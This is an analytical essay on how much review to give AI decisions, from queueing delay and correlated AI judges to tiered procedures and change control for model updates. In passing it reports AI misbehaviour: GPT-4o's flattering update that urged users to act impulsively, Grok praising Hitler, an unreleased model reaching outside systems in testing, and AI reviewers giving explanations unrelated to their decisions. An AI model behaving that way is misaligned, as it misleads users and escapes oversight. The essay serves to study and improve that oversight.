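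In the queueing model, hiring greatly reduces delay. At 95% utilization, adding a second identical team to the same queue would cut the average time from 200 days to about 13. In practice, agencies often don't get the money to hire. In *Agency Delay*, Pierce blames Congress for demanding that agencies do more and harder work, through more burdensome procedures, with shrinking resources. Missouri's agency had between 200 and 300 staff for all its calls and estimated that it needed more than 400 for interviews alone, and it struggled to keep the staff it had. Daw and colleagues calculate that the agency could get the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or required people to renew their benefits less often.

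Growing demand can also outstrip added staff. According to Naito, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload would postpone it by 11.4 years. Naito would instead cap the work that enters review, charge for it by countable features such as the number of pages, and make submissions beyond the cap wait longer. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this delayed the overload by a median of three years more than adding capacity alone.

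Naito's argument applies where anyone may submit and submissions take little effort to produce. Model updates could fit that description, but only a few companies release frontier models, so a regulator can probably hire fast enough to keep up with them. A cap would also be dangerous when repairs are urgent. A developer that has found a hole in its safeguards should not have to wait because it has used up its quota.

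### Suing over delay

American law lets people ask a court to order a decision. The usual test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC, which has no connection with the research group of that name that analyses immigration records. Consumer groups wanted the Federal Communications Commission to decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. On one of the two disputes, the commission had done nothing for almost five years after collecting comments, and had missed the dates it gave to a congressman. The court set out six factors:

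1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. A timetable from Congress can show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when health or welfare is at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider how an order would affect the agency's other priorities.
5. The court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court need not find bad faith.

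The court then avoided applying them. Because the commission had promised new dates, the court kept the case open without ruling on whether the delay was bad enough to justify an order.

Such promises can delay relief for years. An environmental group asked the Environmental Protection Agency in 2007 to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit refused to order a response because the agency had a "concrete timeline" ending in February 2014. The agency missed that date, and the court ordered a decision in August 2015, according to the opinion in Open Casebook. An AI model might be obsolete within a year, so a ruling that took eight years would come too late for its developer.

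The fourth factor matters because an order to speed up one applicant's case can delay the others. When the Mashpee tribe sued over the delay in its petition for federal recognition, ten petitions were waiting, six of them for at least five years, according to the D.C. Circuit (2003). A trial judge ordered officials to take up the Mashpee petition immediately. The D.C. Circuit overturned the order because the judge had not properly considered the groups ahead in the queue.

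The results of lawsuits over delay are also hard to predict. Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* notes that no strict rule defines how long is too long. Gavoor and Platt's *Agency Delay and the Courts* (2025) argues that the remedies are ineffective because judges have confused two separate legal routes for challenging delay. An agency may also be able to end a suit by deciding the plaintiff's case, which leaves everyone else waiting. Tutt, Callahan and colleagues' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (February 2026) asked the Supreme Court to consider whether a claim survives when an agency does this, and whether courts should apply the wording of the statute instead of the six factors. These suits reach only government agencies, so they cannot speed up a developer's internal review board.

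### Whether cheap AI reviewers remove the trade-off

If AI can review a file in minutes, every case might get a thorough review without a queue. Caputo (2026) makes the most developed argument of this kind in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, mainly about agencies that use AI in their own decisions. Officials have always had to sample and prioritise, but an extra AI reviewer costs little and could check every decision. Checking work usually takes less effort than producing it, and an agency can reuse an audit across many cases. Caputo adds that the realistic alternative to AI review is often no review.

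*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives further reasons for optimism. AI systems leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than human work, and they can be monitored continuously, which people would not accept. Automation could also give human researchers more time for oversight.

Caputo writes that the proposal would fail unless the cost of oversight grew more slowly than the complexity of the systems under review, because the new audits would become another layer of procedure. Nobody has yet shown that the cost will grow that slowly. The queueing formula suggests that the proposal could also fail because AI can increase the number of submissions. Suppose AI cuts the human work on each case from 10 days to 4, but developers submit three times as many changes. Utilization rises from 80% to 96%, and the average time per case doubles from 50 days to 100. This bottleneck would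 disappear if AI reviewers were reliable enough to decide cases without human approval.

Using several of them helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their answers with trusted labels. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, they estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

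n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The errors of the ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, although they came from different companies.

Correlation between reviewers makes a second veto much less effective. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers who each passed 20% of unsound models would together pass 4%. With a correlation of 0.56, they would pass about 13%. The correlation might be different for safety reviews, which Hossain and colleagues did not test.

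Other remedies for shared error have had limited success. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge, so combining the two gained little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The probes reduced the share of false claims on which two models wrongly agreed from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate than the written answers, since their errors were at least as correlated.

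A reviewer's ability relative to the model under review also affects its ratings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrate more accurate ones. A regulator that used an older model to check a new frontier model might therefore reject good work, and a regulator that used the developer's own model might be too lenient.

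AI review can still be useful when AI reviewers share errors. Human reviewers also share blind spots, and a single accurate AI reviewer may well do better than a tired official with 8 days for a 10-day job. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples, which shows how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. For safety reviews, the set should include models with known flaws that the reviewers have not seen.

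Better tests do less to answer the objection about accountability. Naito argues that somebody must verify the AI that reviews the files, and that a person who approves a file because an unverified AI approved it has certified something nobody reviewed. A developer appealing a refusal would also need the real reasons, and Caputo accepts that an AI system can give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its decision. He would check every citation against the record, test the stated reasons on similar cases, and audit whether human officials ever overrule the AI. For the most important decisions, he would require officials to write their own reasons.

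These safeguards address much of Naito's objection, since an official can reasonably rely on a tested tool, as doctors rely on laboratory tests. But they also take human time. AI review can make the trade-off much less severe for small, reversible changes, where an official can answer for the system's measured error rate without reading each file. For a major release or a halt, an official still has to understand the case, so these decisions still wait for that official's attention.

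## Setting the level of procedure for each kind of AI decision

Reviewers who spend two weeks on a harmless filter adjustment can't spend that time on the next frontier model. Kaplow (1998) points out in *Accuracy in Adjudication* that greater accuracy is worth far more in some contexts than in others. AI decisions range from rewording a system prompt to publishing a frontier model's weights, so the value of accuracy varies greatly among them. One way to handle this is to sort decisions into tiers and give every decision in a tier the same level of procedure.

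### The extended formula

The idea behind the economic form of the *Mathews* test predates the case. In *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, Posner (1973) described the goal of procedure as minimising the sum of the losses from wrong decisions and the direct cost of the process, such as lawyers' and judges' time. He suggested using this sum to decide who should get a trial-type hearing before an agency deports them or revokes their licence.

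For AI decisions, false clearance and false restraint need separate terms, and so does delay, since a month's wait can cost far more than the reviewers' salaries. For each class of decision, the designer chooses the procedure with the lowest

expected loss = p × m × H + (1 − p) × f × B + R + t × d

where

- p is the chance that a model or change in this class is unsound, so that the decider ought to stop it
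- m is the share of unsound ones that the procedure lets through
- H is the harm from one false clearance
- f is the share of sound ones that the procedure stops
- B is the benefit lost through one false restraint
- R is the cost of the review, to the developer as well as the reviewers
- t is the number of days the procedure takes
- d is the cost of one day's delay

The daily cost d includes the wait that a review causes for other cases in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) studies people who check AI-written drafts and counts the reviewer's limited time against each check. A draft is then worth checking only if its chance of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as reviewers get busier.

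Developers will tend to overstate B and d because they count every lost sale, even when the customer switches to a similar model the same afternoon and loses very little. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) offers a more careful way to estimate the losses from withdrawing software or delaying a launch. It traces each loss to the withdrawn component, avoids counting the same lost customer twice, and assumes that affected businesses respond in the cheapest way open to them.

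### An update and a release

All the numbers in this table are assumed. In both cases a light review catches 60% of defects and a full review catches 80%.

| | Routine update | Frontier release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is unsound | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harm if an unsound one gets through | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Expected harm that full review avoids | $2,000 | $50 million |
| Extra cost of full review | $45,000 | $5 million |
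| Extra delay | 10 days at $10,000 | 30 days at $1 million |
| Total extra cost | $145,000 | $35 million |

For the update, the expected harm avoided is 0.5% × 20% × $2 million, or $2,000, so full review would waste $143,000. For the release, the same improvement in accuracy saves $50 million, for a net gain of $15 million.

Full review of the update would break even only if the harm were $145 million, more than seventy times the assumed figure. A much smaller change would reverse the result for the release. If the chance that the model is unsound is 3% instead of 5%, full review saves only $30 million and is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is 3.5%, and two well-informed people could easily disagree by more than the 1.5 percentage points between that and the assumed 5%.

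The example also assumes that the two reviews stop sound models equally often, so the false-restraint term cancels out. Suppose instead that full review wrongly stops an additional 4% of sound releases, each worth $500 million. That adds $19 million to the cost of full review and again makes the light review better.

A designer can also choose a review between these two in length. Suppose the first ten days of the full review find three-quarters of the additional defects and use the whole $5 million budget. Stopping there would save $37.5 million at a cost of $15 million, a gain of $22.5 million. The last twenty days would save another $12.5 million but cost $20 million in delay.

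In a later article, Kaplow analyses when a multistage process should continue to its next stage, and includes an effect missing from this arithmetic. The prospect of further stages deters both harmful and useful conduct. A developer that expects a thorough review will probably fix more defects before submitting a model, which lowers p, but it may also drop some sound projects.

There is also no single level of confidence at which a developer can always skip review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this for software that reads financial documents, using a condition equivalent to the economic form of the *Mathews* test. The confidence needed to skip review rises with the loss from an error. Suppose a review costs $145,000 and leaves 0.1% of updates defective. If an error would cost $2 million, the developer can skip the review when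 at least about 93% sure that the update is not defective. If an error would cost $200 million, the developer has to be more than 99.8% sure.

### Five sorting questions

Nobody will estimate eight quantities for every change to a system prompt. The person sorting the decisions can ask five questions instead:

1. How many people will the decision reach?
2. Can anyone undo it, and how quickly?
3. How new is the capability?
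4. How urgent is the decision?
5. Does it weaken oversight itself?

Reach raises H and B together, because a model with twice as many users can do roughly twice as much harm and good. Wide reach therefore makes an accurate decision more important, but it doesn't by itself justify refusal. It does justify more review, because testing a model costs about the same however many people will use it.

Being able to undo a decision limits H. If a faulty update does $100,000 of harm a day and the developer removes it after two days, the harm is $200,000. But withdrawing a model may not end the harm. If the model has already given someone instructions for making a pathogen, that person still has them. The question of whether a decision can be undone therefore has to cover its worst plausible effect as well as the release.

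A new capability makes p uncertain, because a developer's record with earlier updates is a good guide to the next one only if it resembles them. The new capability probably also raises m, because nobody has yet written tests that would catch the new kind of failure.

Urgency mostly affects the order of the steps. Suppose a hole in a model's safeguards causes $50,000 of harm a day, and a full review of the repair takes ten days. Waiting for the review would allow $500,000 of harm, so if the repair is easy to remove, the developer should install it at once and review it afterwards. A launch date set to beat a rival can also raise d for the developer, but most of what the developer loses by launching second goes to the rival, so the public has little reason to want a faster decision.

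The question about oversight is needed because some changes do no harm by themselves but make defects harder to catch. If a developer switches off a log that reviewers depend on, no user will notice. But if the share of defects reviewers catch in the next frontier release then falls by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is $50 million.

A single bad answer about reversibility, novelty or oversight can justify a higher tier, so the sorter should not add the answers up. For example, having few users does not make published weights easier to recall.

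### Published tier schemes and what they omit

Canada's federal government does add the answers up. Its scheme covers automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and its percentage score puts the system in one of four levels. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then attaches requirements to each level. As the directive stood in April 2024:

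- Level I required no peer review, notice or special approval
- Level II required review by a qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and a notice in plain language
- Level III added a human who makes the final decision, and approval by the department's deputy head
- Level IV required two experts and approval by the Treasury Board

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* still requires peer review from Level II upwards.

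The scheme's strengths are that anyone can look up the procedure for each level, and that the score reflects how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. But questions about impact carry only 52 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This lowers the level, though uncertainty ought to raise it.

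Departments also score themselves. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. Consultation is worth 10 of those points, so a department can qualify without consulting anyone. The 2024 directive set no deadline for the experts or the approving official, and the harm a delay would cause does not affect the level.

The European Union's AI Act also has four tiers, from prohibited practices to minimal risk, and systems in the high-risk tier must pass an assessment before they go on the market. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, and repeats a criticism that providers largely certify their own systems. Providers of general-purpose models have additional duties if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it treats two nearly identical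 models differently if they fall on opposite sides of it, and it doesn't account for whether a release can be undone.

Other schemes deal with only part of the problem. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the role of human supervisors to a system's risk. Supervisors monitor a low-risk system and step in when needed, but take part in the decisions of a riskier one. This is more useful for deciding how to run a system already in use than for deciding whether to release one.

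Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) come closest to the formula in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and they apply this requirement to the tests that regulators demand of AI developers. A test must provide useful information about the risk, there must be no less burdensome test that is equally informative, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. They would start with less burdensome tests and move to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying.

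Their example is a model that might help criminals find unknown flaws in software. In the cheapest of three tests, the evaluator shows the model which lines of code are vulnerable. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so the evaluator can stop there. A model that passes goes on to more realistic and expensive tests.

Mougan and colleagues say that weighing information against burden is still an open problem. One answer is to use the formula, which values a test by the expected loss it prevents. The formula also supports their approach of starting small, since delay is often most of the burden of a long review.

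### Liability instead of tiers

Some critics would rely much less on sorting by risk in advance. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) examined a draft of the EU Act and argued that risk tiers are a poor fit for such a versatile technology, because the regulator has to work backward from a vast range of possible harms. They also doubted that human overseers would help much, since people can check only a sample of a system's outputs and will usually miss rare failures. They would make liability the main tool, so that firms have to know what went into their systems and how to repair them.

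Liability lets the developer, who usually knows the most about the model, decide how much review to do without waiting in a queue. It works well for routine updates, because a developer that can pay $2 million in damages has good reason to choose the right amount.

Liability works much less well for the release. If the developer can pay at most $1 billion before it goes bankrupt, full review reduces its expected liability by only $10 million (5% × 20% × $1 billion). A developer that bears even a third of the $35 million cost will then skip a review that would have saved the public $50 million. Liability can replace much of the procedure for small decisions, but it can at most supplement procedure for the largest ones.

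### Unknown probabilities and extreme losses

The release example relied on a probability of 5%, but nobody knows the probability for a really new model. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose probability may be impossible to quantify because nothing like it has happened before. He warns that omitting such outcomes could seriously skew the analysis.

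Testing can supply some of the missing numbers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much an evaluator learns when a model passes a test with no harmful answers. The evaluator learns a lot about common failures. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts would have less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts.

The evaluator learns very little about rare failures. Suppose the failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and the evaluator thinks both equally likely. After 520 answers with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, and the lower rate is still half of it, even 100,000 answers with no failures would not halve the odds of the higher rate.

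A better test helps more than a longer one. Kaur imagines a red team (a group that tries to break a model's safeguards) whose methods succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

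Officials can also decide without a precise probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when officials know at least the range of possible outcomes. In the release example, they need only judge whether the chance that the model is unsound is above 3.5%.

Break-even analysis gets much harder when the loss could be extreme. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, the figure American agencies use for safety rules. At that value, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, and a review costing $35 million breaks even if it lowers the probability of those deaths by 3.5 in a million. No one can measure a change that small, so an official could use this argument to justify almost any review.

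But the review has to reduce the risk, and it is often doubtful that it will. In Jones's model, the best level of spending to reduce AI risk is 15.8% of national income when the assumed chance of extinction is 1%, and 8.3% when it is 0.5%. When the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best level can be zero.

Restraint can also have extreme downsides. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks it can be reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, but warns that it can sacrifice enormous benefits or create new dangers. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Under this approach, it is easy to justify delaying a release for two weeks to test whether the model helps with biological weapons, but much harder to justify banning the model indefinitely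 because nobody can rule out a disaster.

### People who are not at the hearing

A developer can hire lawyers to contest a refusal to let it release a model. But usually nobody represents the hospital that criminals might attack with the model, or the patients whom a withheld model might have helped. Posner observed in 1973 that parties spend more on a case when the stakes are higher, which tends to make the result more accurate. In a release decision, the developer may be the only party with much to spend, so higher stakes could make the evidence more one-sided.

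The regulator is supposed to represent the public, but it may lack the resources to do so. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates models, has too small a budget ($15 million) for systematic assessments.

An official advocate for the public could help, but that advocate should not oppose every release. In the release example, catching one more of every hundred unsound models saves $2.5 million on average. If a sound release is worth $500 million, stopping one more of every hundred sound models costs $4.75 million, so an advocate who did both would do more harm than good. It would be better to appoint someone to test the evidence on both sides, including the developer's claims about lost benefits and the regulator's claims about danger.

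A release also affects millions of people at once, and they can't all have hearings. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver without hearing each owner. The owners had to rely on their influence over the officials and legislators responsible. People affected by an AI release have less influence when a private company makes the decision, which is a good reason to publish the grounds for it and invite comments.

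Totals can hide serious harm to a minority. A change that gives 99 million users a benefit of $5 each and costs one million others $400 each has a net benefit of $95 million. Mashaw's objection about equality applies fully here. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, suggests first excluding any use that violates minimum rights and only then comparing the remaining options. This protects the minority if people can agree on the minimum rights, but the proposal is conceptual and includes no test of how it would work. At the least, a decider can report the effect on the worst-affected group separately.

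When a model is released to everyone at once, a mistake in that decision affects every user, and there are no other decisions to average it out. Releasing the model to 1% of users first means an early mistake affects fewer people, and it provides evidence for deciding whether to expand the release, though a rare failure may not show up in such a small group.

### Who assigns the tier

Whoever assigns the tier largely decides how much procedure follows, and both obvious candidates have reasons to get it wrong. A developer that passes off a frontier release as a routine update could save up to $35 million. If inspectors checked one classification in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $350 million to deter this. It would be cheaper to check every major classification by companies that release frontier models, since there are few of them.

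A government can also misuse the power. Sexton complains that the US treated Anthropic's Fable 5 very differently from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model with similar capabilities, and that decisions based on relationships look political even if they are not. An official could use the formula to favour one developer over another, by assuming a 5% chance of an unsound model to require full review of a disfavoured developer's release and a 3% chance to spare a favoured rival.

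Courts may not catch this. In *Deference and Due Process*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that American agencies already do most of the balancing under *Mathews*, and that judges should ask only whether an agency had a rational justification for the process it chose. Judges are badly placed to estimate the risks of an AI model, but a court that asked only that question would accept either 3% or 5%, because an official could rationally justify either figure.

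Publishing the assumptions in advance and using the same ones for similar models would make favouritism easier to see. A developer should be able to appeal its tier in writing, within days, to someone who did not assign it. Because a developer is unlikely to argue that its own tier is too low, outsiders should be able to do so.

### The tiers

Applying the five questions with these safeguards gives something like this:

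| Tier | Typical decisions | Before the decision | Afterwards | Default at deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small reversible changes with familiar effects | Automatic tests, approval by a colleague, a log entry | Full review of a random sample, an address for complaints | The change goes ahead |
| 2 | Larger reversible changes, limits on who may use a model | Notice with grounds, a few days for written objections, a reviewer from outside the team, brief reasons | Monitoring, quick appeal to a different decider | A named senior official decides within days |
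| 3 | Release of a frontier model, changes that weaken oversight or add a dangerous capability | Independent tests in stages, access to the evidence, a public advocate, written findings | Gradual rollout, fresh review on a fixed date, appeal to an outside body | A named senior official decides within days |
| 4 | Publication of a frontier model's weights | Everything in Tier 3, a second independent evaluation, public comment | Incident reports, appeal by the developer after a refusal | Refusal |
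| Urgent track | Deployment halts, urgent repairs | Brief written grounds, a short reply if time allows | The review that would otherwise have come first | A halt lapses unless an official renews it with reasons |

The lapse rule for halts follows Sexton's advice that decisions to block a model should be limited in time and reversible where possible. The strength of evidence an official needs to use the urgent track is a separate question.

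Some small changes belong in a high tier. Suppose a developer relaxes a filter so that a model will answer more questions about viruses. Most users will never notice, and the developer can restore the filter within an hour, but anyone who has received a dangerous answer will still have it. The change therefore belongs in Tier 3.

If random reviews in Tier 1 showed that a class of updates often had costly defects, the developer could move the class up to Tier 2. A harm much smaller than the $145 million needed to justify full review could justify Tier 2's short review.

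## Routine model updates

Most changes to a model in service belong in Tier 1, where automatic tests, a colleague's approval and a log entry are enough. The exceptions are material changes, which are large enough to require fresh review. They are hard to recognise because the developer has to identify them before anyone knows for certain what they will do.

### What changes after release

A developer can train a deployed model further, rewrite its system prompt, adjust its filters, or give it new tools, such as web search or a memory of earlier conversations.

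Further training is the slowest of these updates. OpenAI typically tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year. A system prompt, by contrast, is ordinary text that an engineer can change for every user within minutes. A bad prompt is therefore easy to reverse, but also easy to introduce without anyone else noticing.

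Giving a model a new tool can matter more than updating its weights. A model that can describe how to break into a network can't carry out the attack until the developer lets it run commands on a computer. That access wouldn't change its score on a test of hacking knowledge.

### When a developer has to test again

The large developers have written rules for deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit rule for later versions of a model. Google repeats its full assessment if a version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and it believes the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. After each round of further training, staff compare the new version with the last fully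 assessed one, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. They may also run short versions of the tests for severe risks.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models. It can generally wait until the next report to disclose a change to a safeguard, though it promises to make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. The public might therefore learn of a weaker filter months after it went into use. Anthropic listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current on December 2, 2026.

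Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, if the company's existing safeguards report does not address the risks of that capability. A significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also counts. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, still linked to the 2025 framework.

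Capability is a sensible main trigger, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon is safe in that respect even if its filters fail. But loosening a filter can make a capable model more dangerous without changing its benchmark scores. OpenAI's rule deals with this better than the other two triggers. All three also rely on the developer to interpret words like "significantly" and "meaningful". An outside reviewer could check those interpretations if the developer recorded each comparison, including the ones that led to no further testing.

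The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs must update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, and serious incidents. If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the new risk assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. OpenAI publicly summarizes how it follows the Code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

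The Code's test is better than one based on capability alone because it covers changes to whatever made the model acceptable. If a developer relied on filters to justify releasing a model, a change to those filters is material. However, both the Code and the companies' frameworks might not have caught the most famous faulty update, because it made the model more flattering rather than more capable.

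### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

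The company had several checks in place:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | No launch test measured flattery |
| Experts trying out the model | Some thought it felt slightly off | Managers gave more weight to the other results |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | No block | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
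| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | People often like flattery |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

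The trial with users seems to have been decisive, but it was the least independent of the checks because the company relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in that trial. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would not have helped unless someone measured how much the model flattered them.

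A small set of test prompts would probably have caught the fault. Suppose staff wrote 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan, and sent them to both versions. If the old version endorsed the plan 10% of the time and the new one 25% (invented figures), a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. Writing the prompts might take a few days.

OpenAI had reason to test for flattery, even though no developer can test for everything and the missing test is easier to name in hindsight. It had been discussing the risk for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged flattery. The testers' unease was also a reason to spend those few days finding out what was bothering them. The company has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems, even when the concern rests on testers' impressions and the metrics look good. A simple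 version of this for Tier 1 would move an update to Tier 2 if one tester objects in writing. This adds little work as long as testers rarely object. If they object to every other update, the developer needs a clearer definition of an objection.

### Grok's prompt

OpenAI repaired much of the damage with a quick change to a prompt, but such changes have also caused damage at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

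In February 2025, users found that the prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said that the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process for prompt changes.

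A review process existed in May, but an employee could skip it. An easy remedy is a technical lock that stops the system from installing a new prompt until a second person has approved it. Software companies routinely protect important code this way. After the incident, xAI promised to add checks to prevent unreviewed changes, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could examine them.

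These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. According to xAI, an update late on July 7 to the code that fed instructions to Grok on X restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist material, Grok repeated and extended it, and in some replies it praised Hitler. The faulty code was active for 16 hours. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X, removed instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible, and deleted those.

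Reading the published prompt would not have revealed this fault, because the code added the old instructions separately. A reviewer has to see the complete text that the model receives. Before the update went live, xAI should have assembled that text, compared it with the previous day's, and run Grok on a few hundred hostile posts. xAI simulated the offending conversations afterwards to confirm that the repair worked, and running such simulations beforehand might have taken an hour.

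### Change plans for medical devices

American regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants have long let companies make minor changes without asking each time. A device manufacturer ordinarily needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a metal hip joint, but it would be very slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since a December 2022 change in the law, manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan.

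The FDA's guidance calls for a plan with three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will make each one, including the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and the score the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without another application. If a new version fails the agreed test, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

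A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of intensive care software that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under an agreed plan, the manufacturer could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. But it would need a new application to claim that the software could now predict instability 15 minutes ahead, because doctors would use it for a different purpose.

The same approach would work well for adjusting an AI model's filters. A developer and its reviewer could agree that the developer may relax a filter to reduce mistaken refusals, as long as no more than 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeed. The review then happens once, and each later adjustment only has to pass the attack test.

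However, a plan's usefulness depends on its tests. If OpenAI had written one for GPT-4o's personality in early 2025, it would probably have listed the checks that the April update passed. General-purpose models are also harder to plan for than a device that monitors one medical problem, because further training to improve one skill can affect answers on any subject. A plan for new weights therefore needs to include tests of behaviour that the developer did not intend to change.

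### The nuclear industry's screening questions

Under a federal rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, a nuclear plant's operator compares each change with the plant's safety analysis rather than listing its future changes. The safety analysis is a long document that describes how the plant works and why its accidents would remain within limits.

The operator first screens the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a function that the safety analysis relies on. Repainting an office could not, so the operator records the answer and goes ahead. If the change could have such an effect, the operator works through eight further questions. It must get the regulator's approval if the change would do any of the following:

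1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction
5. make a different type of accident possible
6. make a malfunction with a different result possible
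7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from the method of analysis used to show that the plant is safe

A change to the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, always needs approval. When the operator makes a change without approval, it must keep a written record of its reasons and send the regulator a summary at least every two years. Until 1999, almost any possible increase in risk required approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then added the word "minimal" to the rule so that operators would not have to apply for approval of trivial changes.

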